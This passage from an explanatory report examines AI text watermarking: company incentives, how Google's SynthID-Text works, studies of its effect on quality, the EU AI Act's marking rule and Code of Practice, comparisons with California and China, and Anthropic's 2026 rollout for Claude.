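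OpenAI chose a compromise of this kind for images and could have done the same for text. In May 2024 it invited research laboratories and research-oriented journalism nonprofits to apply for access to a classifier that detected images from its DALL-E 3 model. The classifier recognised about 98% of those images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images not made by AI. Partnership on AI's *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL-E image* links this slow release to the lesson of the withdrawn text classifier.

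The main objection to marking itself is the loss of users, and even this depends on what users expect a detector to do. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) models writers who face a penalty if a detector flags their work. If evasion is impossible, or becomes less worthwhile the further a text is above the detector's threshold, the detector lowers every writer's use of language models or leaves it unchanged. The model covers language model use in general, so it does not predict how many people would move from ChatGPT to an unmarked rival. But in the model, the penalty for being caught deters use, so a mark with no available detector should drive away fewer people, unless they expect the company to release one later.

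With private marking, however, the company bears the cost of running the watermark and any public distrust of it, while teachers and readers get nothing they can use. The company would gain little beyond a way to investigate misuse and to keep its own models' output out of future training data, a benefit that *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) discusses.

### The cost of marking alone

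Aaronson gave the competitive explanation most directly in January 2025, when he told Axios that "every company is leery of doing this unilaterally" because some customers might leave for other chatbots. In his October 2025 talk, he named this fear as one of OpenAI's reasons for never deploying his method.

The fear of losing users to a rival could keep a whole industry from watermarking. Suppose two companies have 100 users each. If only one company marks its text, it loses ten users, of whom eight switch to the rival and two stop using chatbots. If both companies mark their text, users can't switch to an unmarked rival, and each company loses only one. These numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from OpenAI's survey.

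| Illustration: change in users | B marks | B does not mark |
|---|---|---|
| **A marks** | A −1, B −1 | A −10, B +8 |
| **A does not mark** | A +8, B −10 | A 0, B 0 |

Company A has more users if it does not watermark its text, whatever company B does. If B watermarks, A gets +8 by not watermarking, instead of −1. If B does not, A gets 0 instead of −10. B is in the same position, so neither company watermarks.

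On these numbers, both companies do best when neither watermarks its text. This leaves other people worse off, such as teachers and readers who cannot tell where a text came from. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) makes the general point that the party that pays for a watermark may not be the one that benefits from it. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) adds that AI providers have little motivation to produce evidence that their own tools were involved.

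The game becomes a collective-action problem for the companies if they also gain from marking. Suppose that each company that marks makes AI text more traceable, which is worth as much as two extra users to both companies, perhaps because it reduces pressure from schools and legislators. Both then end up at +3 if both mark and at 0 if neither does, so they would rather both mark than neither. But a company that marks alone ends up at −8 while its rival ends up at +10, so each still does better by not marking. An informal agreement would be fragile for the same reason. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* points out that once marking became standard, a company could charge extra for unmarked text.

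The benefits of being the only company to watermark may also be small. Willison argued that a determined cheat could choose one of several capable chatbots without a watermark, so a company that watermarked alone would put itself at a disadvantage without solving the problem. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) gives another reason to wait, since a company may have to replace an early system once a common standard arrives.

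A rule that binds every company changes their incentives only if the expected penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain. In the table, a company whose rival marks its text gains nine users by leaving its own unmarked, so the expected penalty has to be worth more than nine users. If a regulator catches only one unmarked company in ten, the penalty itself has to be worth more than 90 users. The easier it is for outsiders to check for a mark, the smaller the penalty can be.

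If competition was the main obstacle, a rule requiring all companies to mark their text should lead them to start around the time it takes effect, even if the technology has not improved much. They should lose few users, and they should be reluctant to mark text where the rule does not apply and rivals still leave theirs unmarked. OpenAI's later behaviour broadly fits these predictions. In October 2026 it extended its provenance work to text in the EU "to comply with the EU AI Act" (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026).

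The rival explanation is that the technology was not good enough. OpenAI had already embarrassed itself with one unreliable detector, and in March 2023 University of Maryland researchers concluded that nobody could reliably detect AI text in practice, according to TechSpot. Even when OpenAI started marking text, its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) called watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations. Its 2026 detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%, but only 17% after a quarter of the words were changed, according to Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026). These figures do not measure the 2023 tool, but they make OpenAI's doubts about robustness more credible.

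The EU rollout cannot show which explanation is right, because a company that feared losing users and one that considered its watermark too weak would both obey the law, and both would probably mark no more text than they had to. The evidence from 2023 and 2024 is more informative. OpenAI had a tool that its own documents rated highly and that did not reduce quality, and it specifically asked users what they would do if a rival had no watermark. The fear of losing users was therefore probably a major factor in the decision. It is much less certain that OpenAI would have released the watermark without that fear, since the objections to a public detector would have remained.

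Neither explanation easily accounts for why Google began watermarking Gemini's text in 2024, before any law required it and while its main competitors still left theirs unmarked.

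## Google's watermarking of Gemini text since 2024

On 14 May 2024 Google announced that it was adding a watermark to text generated in the Gemini app and on its website. SynthID, the company's family of watermarks, had previously covered only images and audio, according to Axios' *Google devises new watermark for AI-made text* (2024).

Google DeepMind acknowledged in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) that a thorough rewrite or a translation could greatly reduce the detector's confidence, that factual answers leave little room for a watermark, and that the technique would not directly stop motivated attackers. Three months later, OpenAI gave ease of removal as a reason for not releasing its own watermark, whereas Google had gone ahead despite knowing of the same weakness.

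### Which Gemini text carries the mark

Google published its method on 23 October 2024 in a *Nature* paper by Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. It released the code the same day through Hugging Face, whose post *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) explains how developers can add the watermark to their own models. Each developer chooses a key, and Google uses its own keys for Gemini, so the open-source detector cannot identify Gemini's text.

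Coverage beyond the app and website is much harder to establish. Other companies' software uses the models through the Gemini API. In August 2026, a game developer in the EU who needed to document the API's watermarking for a legal compliance file asked about it on Google's developer forum, in the thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* Google's documentation mentioned text marking only for the app and website, and the data returned with a live answer contained no sign of a mark.

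A Google representative replied that API text had no watermark and that the company had no plans to add one. On 19 August the representative corrected this and said that Google does watermark API text, as well as text from AI Studio, its site for developers, and from its coding tool Antigravity. Other developers then asked when the watermarking had started and whether it applied to Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for businesses. By November Google had answered only that it doesn't publish activation dates for individual models, and it had not addressed Vertex AI specifically.

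| Source of the Gemini text | Watermarked? | Since when |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app and website | Yes | May 2024 |
| Gemini API, AI Studio, Antigravity | Yes, according to Google's forum reply | Not disclosed |
| Vertex AI | No specific answer | Not disclosed |

Google's early adoption is therefore well documented only for its consumer chatbot. It may have watermarked API text since 2024, or started shortly before the European rule took effect in August 2026. It signed the EU's code of practice on 24 July, as Massin (2026) announced in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*.

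### How the tournament picks a word

Like Aaronson's rule, SynthID-Text changes only how the server picks each token. The server draws several candidates at random according to the model's probabilities, so a likely token can be drawn more than once. It then combines the key with the last four tokens to give every candidate a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a knockout tournament. In each round, the server pairs the candidates, keeps the higher-scoring one from each pair, and breaks ties at random.

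A tournament of two rounds needs four candidates. Suppose that after "The weather today was cold and" the model gives three words the probabilities below, and the key produces these scores:

| Word | Probability | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "overcast" | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| "grey" | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| "windy" | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The server happens to draw "overcast", "grey", "windy" and "overcast" again.

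- In the first match, "grey" beats "overcast" by 1 to 0.
- In the second, "windy" and the other "overcast" both score 0, and the coin toss favours "windy".
- In the final, "grey" beats "windy" by 1 to 0, so the server writes "grey".

A different draw could have produced a different winner. How often "grey" wins with these scores depends on G, the total probability of the words that score 1 in a round. Each round multiplies the probability of those words by 2 − G and the probability of all other words by 1 − G. In round 1, only "grey" scores 1, so G is 0.3. The probability of "grey" rises to 0.3 × 1.7 = 0.51, and that of "overcast" falls to 0.35. In round 2, both words score 1, so G is 0.86 and "grey" wins with a probability of 0.51 × 1.14, or about 0.58.

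The key has nearly doubled the chance of "grey" at this point in the text. At other points it will give "grey" zeros and make it less likely. The watermark multiplies a word's probability by 1 + g − G, where g is the word's score. Since g and G both average one half over all keys, the average multiplier is 1, so on average "grey" keeps the 30% chance that the model gave it.

Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. A literal tournament of that size would need more than a billion candidates for each token, but a program can apply the multipliers directly. In their test on Gemma 7B, a small open Google model, 30 rounds increased the time per token by 0.57%, from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds.

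The detector recalculates the scores of the words in a finished text and averages them. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, and marked text should average higher. In the example, "grey" contributes two scores of 1.

Each round leaves less randomness in the model's choice of word, so after 30 rounds the key largely determines the result. This could cause the same loops as Aaronson's rule when a phrase recurs. Google's researchers prevent them by switching the watermark off for one token whenever the preceding four-token sequence has already appeared in the answer. Separate answers to the same prompt still become more alike, as the researchers acknowledge in their paper.

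### A stronger mark at the cost of quality

SynthID-Text preserves the model's probabilities on average only when two candidates compete in each match. It also has a setting with three or more, which makes the watermark easier to detect but changes those probabilities.

In a round where two words have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the key gives them different scores, the likelier word wins a two-candidate match 84% of the time when its score is 1 and 36% when its score is 0. These average exactly 60%, the word's original probability. With three candidates, the figures are 93.6% and 21.6%. The wider gap makes the watermark easier to detect, but the average falls to 57.6%, so the server picks the less likely word too often, and such shifts add up over many rounds.

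According to the 2024 paper, Gemini uses the setting that preserves the probabilities. In the researchers' tests of that setting, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than Aaronson's rule in text of the same length, particularly when the model had little choice of words. The two methods performed about equally well when it had more choice.

However, an independent test found a fairly weak signal. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) ran Google's open-source code on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. At a false positive rate of 1%, their detector found 39% of watermarked 200-token prose passages from each model, and 56% to 59% of 400-token passages. On code, it did little better than chance. Their detector used a simple average of the scores. Google's release also includes a detector trained on examples, which might have found more. Neither set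 of results gives the detection rate for Gemini.

### The live experiment on Gemini users

Before adopting the watermark, Google tested it in Gemini by sending a random fraction of users' queries to a watermarked version of the model and an equal number to an unmarked version. Dathathri and colleagues then compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on about 20 million answers from the two versions.

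Watermarked answers had a 0.01% higher thumbs-up rate and a 0.02% lower thumbs-down rate than unwatermarked ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both rates are shares of all ratings, so a rise in one implies a fall in the other, and the two results are effectively one measurement.

The main strength of this design is random assignment, which makes the two groups comparable. A clear difference in ratings would therefore have been evidence that the watermark had an effect. The users were also asking their own questions, on a scale that no panel of paid raters could match.

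But most users never rate an answer, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 20 million received a rating. If users rated one in a hundred, each group would have had about 100,000 ratings. With about 70% of them positive, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 0.4 percentage points. A loss of quality in one kind of task could easily fall within that margin. For example, if code made up 5% of the rated answers and approval of code fell by three points, the overall rate would drop by only 0.15 points.

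The experiment also measured whether people liked an answer rather than whether it was right, and someone may approve a fluent answer with a mistake in it. Ratings of single answers would not reveal the loss of variety either, since each user normally sees one answer and doesn't know what others received.

Nemecek and colleagues object that Google ran the experiment itself and reported only totals, so nobody outside the company could check the result. They add that the setting Google tested preserves quality by construction. This second point is a little unfair, because the experiment provided some evidence that Google's particular choice of key did no obvious harm.

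Google's researchers asked raters to compare watermarked and unwatermarked answers from Gemma 7B to 3,000 questions. The questions came from ELI5, a collection of English questions that need answers several sentences long. The raters showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. The researchers published the answers and ratings so that others could examine them.

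Small differences should be easier to spot when raters see the answers side by side than in the live test. But the raters judged a small model on one kind of English prose, so their findings may not extend to Gemini, other languages or code. A finding of no significant difference can also mean the study was too small to detect one.

### The 2026 dispute over quality

In August 2026, nearly two years after these results, Anthropic announced that it would watermark Claude's text with a method based on SynthID-Text, which set off a public argument over whether watermarks spoil writing. According to Keyvan (2026), in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, the technology writer John Gruber called the mark a "perversion of writing" and thought it unacceptable for a tool to "sacrifice an iota" of clarity or quality to record where a text came from.

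Gruber's principle is reasonable, but it applies only if the watermark replaces a better word with a worse one. An unmarked model's word choices are also partly random, and in the setting Google describes, the watermark changes only the source of that randomness. The companies have not always explained this clearly. Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that SynthID worked by "modulating the likelihood of tokens being generated", which is true under any one key but sounds as if the model's preferences had changed overall. Gruber's objection would be sound against the setting with three or more candidates per match.

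Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice, replied to the critics that quality suffers only in very short texts, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. Her reply does not fit SynthID-Text well, because the setting that preserves probabilities does so for every token, however long the text is. Short texts are a problem for the detector, which has too little evidence to work with. Bontcheva may have meant that a company would need a stronger, distorting mark to make short texts detectable.

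Nemecek and colleagues provide the best independent evidence so far. They generated one watermarked and two unwatermarked answers to each of 500 open-ended questions. The two unwatermarked answers used different random numbers, so comparing them shows how much ordinary runs differ. The researchers also decided in advance how small a difference would count as no difference, which makes their result more informative than a failure to find an effect.

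Both models stayed within those limits on prose. An AI judge that did not know which answers were watermarked scored the watermarked ones at 50.1% on Gemma and 51.5% on Llama (50% means no preference). Perplexity, which measures how poorly another model predicts a text, fell by 0.3% on each model. On Llama, changing the random numbers without adding a watermark changed perplexity by 1.5%.

The results for code were mixed. The researchers used each method to generate ten solutions to each of 364 programming problems. Gemma's watermarked solutions passed their tests 61.8% of the time, against 61.4% for unwatermarked ones. Llama's pass rate fell from 63.8% to 60.7% with watermarking, a drop too large to be explained by sampling chance. An unlucky watermarking key may have caused the drop, though the study did not test this. Solutions to the same problem often begin with the same tokens, so a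 key that favours a bad early token could make several of them fail. Repeating the test with many keys would show whether the drop persists.

The complaint that watermarking makes prose worse has little support, at least in this setting, but watermarking could plausibly make code slightly worse on some models.

Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax* tested six models and found that SynthID-Text can change whether a model refuses harmful requests, depending on the model and the watermarking key. Hale (2026) reported the finding in September in *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable*. Google's live experiment was poorly suited to detecting such an effect because it pooled ratings from every kind of request.

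### Why Google met little protest

Nemecek and colleagues call the response to Anthropic's announcement the largest public test of AI watermarking they know of, with thousands of people arguing online and some reportedly cancelling subscriptions. By then, Google had been marking Gemini's text for more than two years without a comparable outcry. No study has established why, so the explanations below are inferences.

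The simplest explanation is that few people knew. The sociologist Erz (2026) wrote in *On AI Text Watermarking* on 22 August that text had "thus far" not been a target of watermarking, although Google had announced its text watermark in 2024 and described it in one of the best-known scientific journals. Even the Google representative on the developer forum was initially wrong about the watermark's coverage of the API. Readers can't see the watermark, and the post that introduced it also introduced one for Google's new video generator.

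Google's handling of visible marks fits this explanation. Bonk (2026) reported in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* that the company decided in August 2026 to make these marks removable while keeping the invisible SynthID mark. That suggests Google expects users to mind visible marks much more than invisible ones.

The lack of a public detector probably helped too. Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone in October 2026, but the tool doesn't accept text, so a student who used Gemini for an essay had little reason to fear that a teacher would find the mark. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had no public detector either when the protests began. But Anthropic had promised one, and people may have reacted to the prospect of others testing their writing.

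The two companies also reached different audiences. Google's 2024 announcement concerned a consumer chatbot, while the loudest complaint in 2026 was about code. Google had made no announcement about the Gemini API for programmers to object to. By 2026, a European law also backed watermarking and other large companies were adopting it, so unhappy users had fewer alternatives without watermarks and a political target for their complaints.

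The most likely main reason users did not protest seems to be that few had heard of the watermark. If so, Google's experience is little evidence of how users would respond to a watermark they knew about, which is what OpenAI had asked its users in 2023. It does show that a company could run a text watermark in a major chatbot by 2024 without an obvious drop in user ratings. This weakens the argument that the technology for marking text was not ready, but it does not resolve OpenAI's doubts about a public detector, because Google has not offered one for Gemini's text.

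## The European Union's marking rule and its code of practice

Google began marking Gemini's text voluntarily, but most of its competitors waited for Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The article explicitly covers text, which the White House commitments left out, and a public authority can inspect companies and fine those that break the rule.

### Who has to mark what

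The duty falls on providers, the companies that develop AI systems, or have them developed, and offer them under their own name. If a system generates synthetic audio, images, video or text, its provider must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The provider's technical methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the rule can also cover narrow tools such as voice cloners.

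The feasibility clause matters a great deal for text because a thorough paraphrase removes the watermarks companies use today, so a company can argue that nothing more robust is feasible. To rebut this, a regulator would have to show that a more robust watermark existed at a reasonable cost.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a provider has to comply, wherever it is based, if it offers its system in the EU or if people use the output there, although incidental or unforeseeable use is not enough by itself. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide, while OpenAI has limited its text watermark to the EU.

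Article 50 covers open-source AI systems, but not a developer that publishes only a model, without an application around it. A company that builds a chatbot on that model becomes the provider and must ensure that the chatbot's text is marked. The Commission encourages model developers to build marking in, but someone who runs an open model on a home computer may still get text that nobody had a duty to mark.

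The article also exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or that do not substantially change the user's input. The European Commission gives spelling and grammar correction as examples in a press release. The exemption is easy to apply to a spellchecker but harder to apply to a chatbot, which might correct someone's commas in one answer and write an essay in the next. If a researcher found an unmarked paragraph from a chatbot, the company might reply that the user had only asked for proofreading. For a fair test, the researcher therefore has to ask the chatbot for new text.

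### The separate duty to label published text

Article 50(4) places a different duty on deployers, the organisations and professionals that use AI systems. They must use a visible label, rather than a hidden mark, to tell readers when AI has generated or manipulated a text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. A newspaper can omit the label if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it.

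The same article can therefore fall under one duty but not the other. A newspaper that edits and publishes a chatbot's draft may not need to label it, but the AI company should still have marked the text. The Commission gives homework as an example of personal use, so a student who has AI write an essay has no duty under the Act to disclose it. This does not release the chatbot's provider from marking the text.

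Watermark detectors would be of limited use in enforcing the labels. They might show that a news story contains text generated by ChatGPT, but not whether an editor read it before publication.

### Dates, inspectors and fines

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its transparency duties were to apply two years later. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to give systems already on the market four more months to comply with the marking rule. The European Commission's information page on the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives both deadlines.

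| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 June 2026 | The Commission publishes the final Code of Practice |
| 20 July 2026 | The Commission approves the content of its Guidelines |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 starts to apply |
| 2 December 2026 | The transition for older systems ends |
| 2 February 2027 | Signatories must have made their detectors interoperable |

Ball (2026) observed in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that most of the chatbots people used in the summer of 2026 qualified for the grace period. Models launched after 2 August had to mark their output from the first day. Jarovsky (2026) confirmed in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* on 2 December that the grace period had expired.

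The official guidance came late. Companies had 53 days between the final Code and the start of the rule, and only 13 after the Commission settled the wording of its Guidelines. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) says the Guidelines would apply only after the Commission had formally adopted them in every EU language. Even then they are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

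The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises the largest developers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives it exclusive responsibility, with some exceptions, for systems built on a general-purpose model when one company or corporate group develops both, as with ChatGPT, Claude and the Gemini app. National authorities supervise most other providers, such as a start-up whose chatbot runs on another company's model. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act against a system the office supervises, the office has four months to announce whether it will.

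The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises, and impose fines and periodic penalties. During an investigation, it can also make a company's commitments binding, so the company could be fined for breaking a promise, such as one about watermark coverage.

According to Jarovsky, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million, which include the leading AI companies. If the AI Office caught one offender in ten, the maximum fine would cost an offender 0.3% of its turnover on average. A company that expected marking to cost 1% of its turnover would then expect to save money by breaking the rule and risking the fine.

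In practice, the office should catch a company with no watermark at all much more often than that, because it can ask for the detector and test it on new output. It can also order a company to withdraw a system from the market, which would cost far more than 3% of annual turnover if the system were the company's main product. A company that marked its chat app but left a business product unmarked would be harder to catch.

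No fine under Article 50(2) appears to have become public by early December 2026, which is unsurprising because the deadline for older systems had only just passed.

### How the Code treats text

Article 50(2) does not specify a technique. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) fills in the details for companies that choose to sign it. Six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments. The code uses "will" for measures that signatories must take and "encouraged" or "may" for optional ones.

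Signatories must generally add both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark to images, audio, video, and text in files such as PDFs and Word documents. Free-form text, such as an answer in a chat window, needs only the watermark because it cannot carry metadata.

Text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, needs no watermark. The drafters expect this limit to fall as the methods improve. For now it exempts much of the text people produce with chatbots, including most short emails and social media posts. Aaronson hoped in 2022 that watermarks would expose mass propaganda comments on blogs, but a typical blog comment is below the limit.

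According to a summary on Mondaq, an earlier draft of the Code let providers rely on fingerprinting or logging where neither metadata nor watermarking was reliable, as with text. Logging means keeping a searchable archive of answers, which Aaronson had considered for OpenAI. In the final Code, logging is optional and does not satisfy the requirements on its own.

This change makes checking easier because a watermark stays in the text, so anyone with a working detector can test a passage years later. A log contains only what the company chose to keep, and outsiders depend on the company to search it. Under the Code, a company that replaces its detector must make sure the new one can still detect old marks, and a company that shuts its detector down without a replacement must hand it over to the authorities.

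### Detectors and the people who must get them

Signatories must offer a free detector, although smaller ones may charge heavy users. They can run an online service, release software, or publish a specification from which others can build a detector. If the general public may see the AI content, they must normally have access to the detector.

As an exception for free-form text, a company may restrict its watermark detector to verified experts if the detector is less reliable and could give misleading results. These experts include regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups. A university could therefore have access when a student it accuses of cheating does not. Bontcheva and colleagues intend the restriction to end when better detectors arrive, but they set no date.

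Users must be able to download a digitally signed record of a result. The record includes a timestamp and a hash, a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone alters the text. In 2023, Daniel Filan asked Aaronson how investigators would know whether OpenAI had really run its detector. The signed record partly answers that question, because a company cannot later deny the answer it gave about a particular letter. The signature does not prove that the answer was right, and a company that wanted to hide its model's involvement could sign a false one.

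The Code also requires a detector's results to include any additional information the watermark contains, which bears on privacy. A company that hid account numbers in its text would have to show them to the people using its detector, or break the Code. But an expert who saw no account number in the results could not tell, without the watermarking software, whether the company had left one out.

The last date in the table concerns people who do not know which company's model might have written a text and would otherwise have to try one detector after another. Signatories can solve this with a common way of querying each other's detectors, a publicly readable signpost in the content that points to the right detector, a shared detection service, or another equally effective method. A signpost is difficult in free-form text because it would have to be a second mark in the same words, and the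 Code does not allow the second mark to weaken the first.

### Testing without a pass mark

Signatories must test their marks and detectors before releasing a system and regularly afterwards. They must demonstrate "low error rates" on content of different lengths and kinds, including content that their own systems did not produce, but the Code sets no numerical limit for those rates.

Bontcheva and colleagues also define the error rate oddly, as the probability that a detector wrongly classifies content as AI-generated. This covers false positives but not missed watermarks. Elsewhere in the Code, they ask how accurately the detector finds marks in unaltered content, so a company that reported only false positives would not be following the Code properly. But the Code sets no threshold for either rate.

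The robustness requirement looks much stricter, because it covers ordinary changes such as replacing words, paraphrasing, and translating a text into another language and back. But it applies only as far as is technically feasible and in line with the state of the art, so a company can acknowledge that its mark does not survive translation and still comply. Without that qualification, probably none of the watermarks now used on chatbot text would pass.

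Until the field has recognised benchmarks, companies test against their own. Inviting independent experts is optional. Companies must keep a high-level description of how they comply. If a supervising authority makes a reasoned request, they must provide that description and access to their marking and detection systems.

With this access, the AI Office could check much more than Wang and colleagues, who had to rely on what companies published when they scored the White House commitments. It can generate text with a company's product, run the company's detector on it and compare the result with the company's own figures. The public may learn little from such an inspection, however, because the authorities must protect trade secrets and the Code does not require companies to publish their test results.

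Coverage and writing quality get less attention. Signatories do not have to publish a list of the models, products and settings that carry the mark, although the developer who asked Google about the Gemini API needed this information for a compliance file. The watermark must be imperceptible to readers, but no measure requires companies to test whether marked answers are as good as unmarked ones.

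### Who signed, and what difference it makes

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. On 21 September, the Commission's list had 95 signatories for the provider section and 192 for the labelling section, with many organisations on both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the provider section. Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot had not signed it.

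The total is a poor guide to how much AI text the Code covers, since the provider list also includes the airline Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council. Only six of the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments were on the EU's provider list: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These six probably produce a large share of the world's chatbot text. Amazon and Apple had also promised the US government to mark AI content, but they had not signed the Code.

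Companies that don't sign the Code have the same legal duty as those that do, but signatories can show more easily that they comply. According to the European Commission, signatories can rely on the Code's measures, whereas other companies must demonstrate that their own methods are adequate, and different national authorities will assess these methods individually. Dealing with several authorities may worry a small company that sells in many countries. It should worry Amazon or xAI less, because the AI Office alone would generally supervise a chatbot that either company had built on its own model. Even for signatories, the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

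A signature also gives outsiders specific promises to check. If OpenAI refused a qualified researcher access to its text detector, the researcher could cite the measure that requires such access. Against xAI, the researcher could cite only the Act's requirement that output be "detectable", and xAI could argue that some other arrangement met that requirement.

How much this difference matters depends on how regulators interpret the law. The Commission says the Code adds no obligations beyond those in the Act, and the Code describes its mandatory measures as necessary for a signatory to comply with Article 50(2). If both statements are correct, regulators could expect nearly the same measures from everyone, signatory or not.

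### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) applies to AI providers with more than one million monthly users. The legislature passed it in 2024 and later moved its start to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU rule. The law requires providers to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, and to offer the public a free detector. It does not cover text. The state's attorney general and local government lawyers can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

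China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, cover text. Providers must add a visible notice at the beginning, middle or end of a text, or beside it on the screen. They must also record their identity and a content number in file metadata. The measures encourage watermarks in the content itself but do not require them.

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers chatbot text? | Yes, from 200 tokens under the Code | No | Yes |
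| Mark required for text | Watermark in the words, under the Code | None | Visible notice, and metadata in files |
| Who can check it? | Authorities and verified experts | The public, but only for images, video and audio | Anyone who sees the notice or opens the file's metadata |

A Chinese inspector can check a chatbot's labels by using the chatbot, without a key or detector. But if a user copies a paragraph without the notice, the metadata is lost too. Providers may also omit the visible notice at a user's request if they have explained the user's labelling duty and keep a record for at least six months. Under the EU's approach, the mark stays in the text when it is copied, but finding it requires the company's detector. China's rule is therefore easier to enforce against providers, while the EU's is more useful to someone who comes across the text later.

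### Arguments for and against the rule

The best argument for the rule is that it removes the disadvantage of being the only company to mark its text. That disadvantage probably kept OpenAI from adopting a watermark. Several leading companies that had gone years without a text watermark adopted one within a few months of the deadline, which is good evidence that the law changed what companies do, but not that the marks reduce any harm.

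The Commission hopes the rule will reduce fraud, impersonation and misinformation on a large scale. For text, this is probably the weakest argument for the rule. An organised fraudster can paraphrase the output, use an open model without a watermark, or keep each message under 200 tokens. The rule is more likely to help with people who take no precautions, such as website owners who publish unedited chatbot articles.

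Ball objects that even a working mark does not inform the people it is supposed to protect, a problem she calls "Machine-Only Transparency". Someone who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark, even when the provider has done everything Article 50(2) requires. Her criticism is stronger for text, since ordinary readers may not have access to a detector.

Companies can reasonably defend restricting access to detectors for now, because a public detector could lead to false accusations and they can still open a better one later to check the text they mark today. That defence weakens the longer the restriction lasts, and companies have little reason to hurry, because a public detector would make their marks more noticeable to users who dislike them.

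Another objection is that a company can meet the requirements with a mark that hardly works, because the Code sets no minimum detection rate. The drafters had a good reason to avoid a single minimum for all text. A watermark that is easy to find in a 400-token story may be undetectable in 400 tokens of code, so the same threshold would be trivial for stories or impossible for code. The AI Office could avoid this problem by setting a threshold for one well-defined case, such as requiring detectors to find 90% of unedited 500-token essays at a false positive rate of 1%. The Code allows for such a test, since companies may use their internal benchmarks only until recognised ones emerge.

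## Anthropic's worldwide watermark on Claude text in 2026

Anthropic signed the Code in July 2026 and described how it would comply on a help page. The press first reported this on 11 August, nine days after Article 50 began to apply. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* that Claude's text would carry a watermark worldwide, not only in the EU.

The help page called the watermark "imperceptible" but did not explain how it worked. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, guessed that Anthropic would hide invisible characters between the visible ones. In his post *Anthropic Posts ‘How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content’* (2026), he called the page "infuriatingly opaque".

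On 14 August Anthropic published a fuller explanation. The watermark adds no hidden characters and is a version of SynthID-Text, Google's method for Gemini. Anthropic's description matches the SynthID-Text setting that preserves the model's probabilities. But Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not published its exact production settings, so outsiders cannot confirm that it uses this one.

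Some press reports said Claude's text had carried the mark since 2 August. That is doubtful, because the explanation of 14 August still referred to "future" models. The users who protested that week were probably objecting to an announcement rather than to marked text they had read.

### The reason for marking text worldwide

Anthropic said it was applying the watermark globally "at launch" because it did not yet have a "durable way" to limit it by region. In Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), Gruber found this hard to believe of a company reportedly seeking a stock market valuation of $2 trillion. He concluded that either the difficulty was real and no cause for concern, or Anthropic had little control over its own technology.

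Switching the watermark off for some requests should be easy, since the server only has to use ordinary random numbers for them. Knowing which requests to exempt is harder. An American company might build a customer service tool on Claude and use it to answer Europeans, and the AI Act can apply when people use the output in the EU. Anthropic would see a request from an American server without knowing where the reader was. This difficulty may be what the company meant by "durable", though it did not say so. Two months later, OpenAI limited its text watermark to the EU, so some kind of regional limit was possible.

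A company mainly worried about losing customers would probably also have limited the mark to the EU. Outside the EU, the Act did not require Anthropic to mark text that nobody in the EU would use, and ChatGPT's text stayed unmarked. OpenAI had asked its users about a nearly identical situation in 2023. Anthropic may have expected few people to leave, or it may have thought that a regional limit would cost more than the customers it saved were worth.

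### Coverage by model and platform

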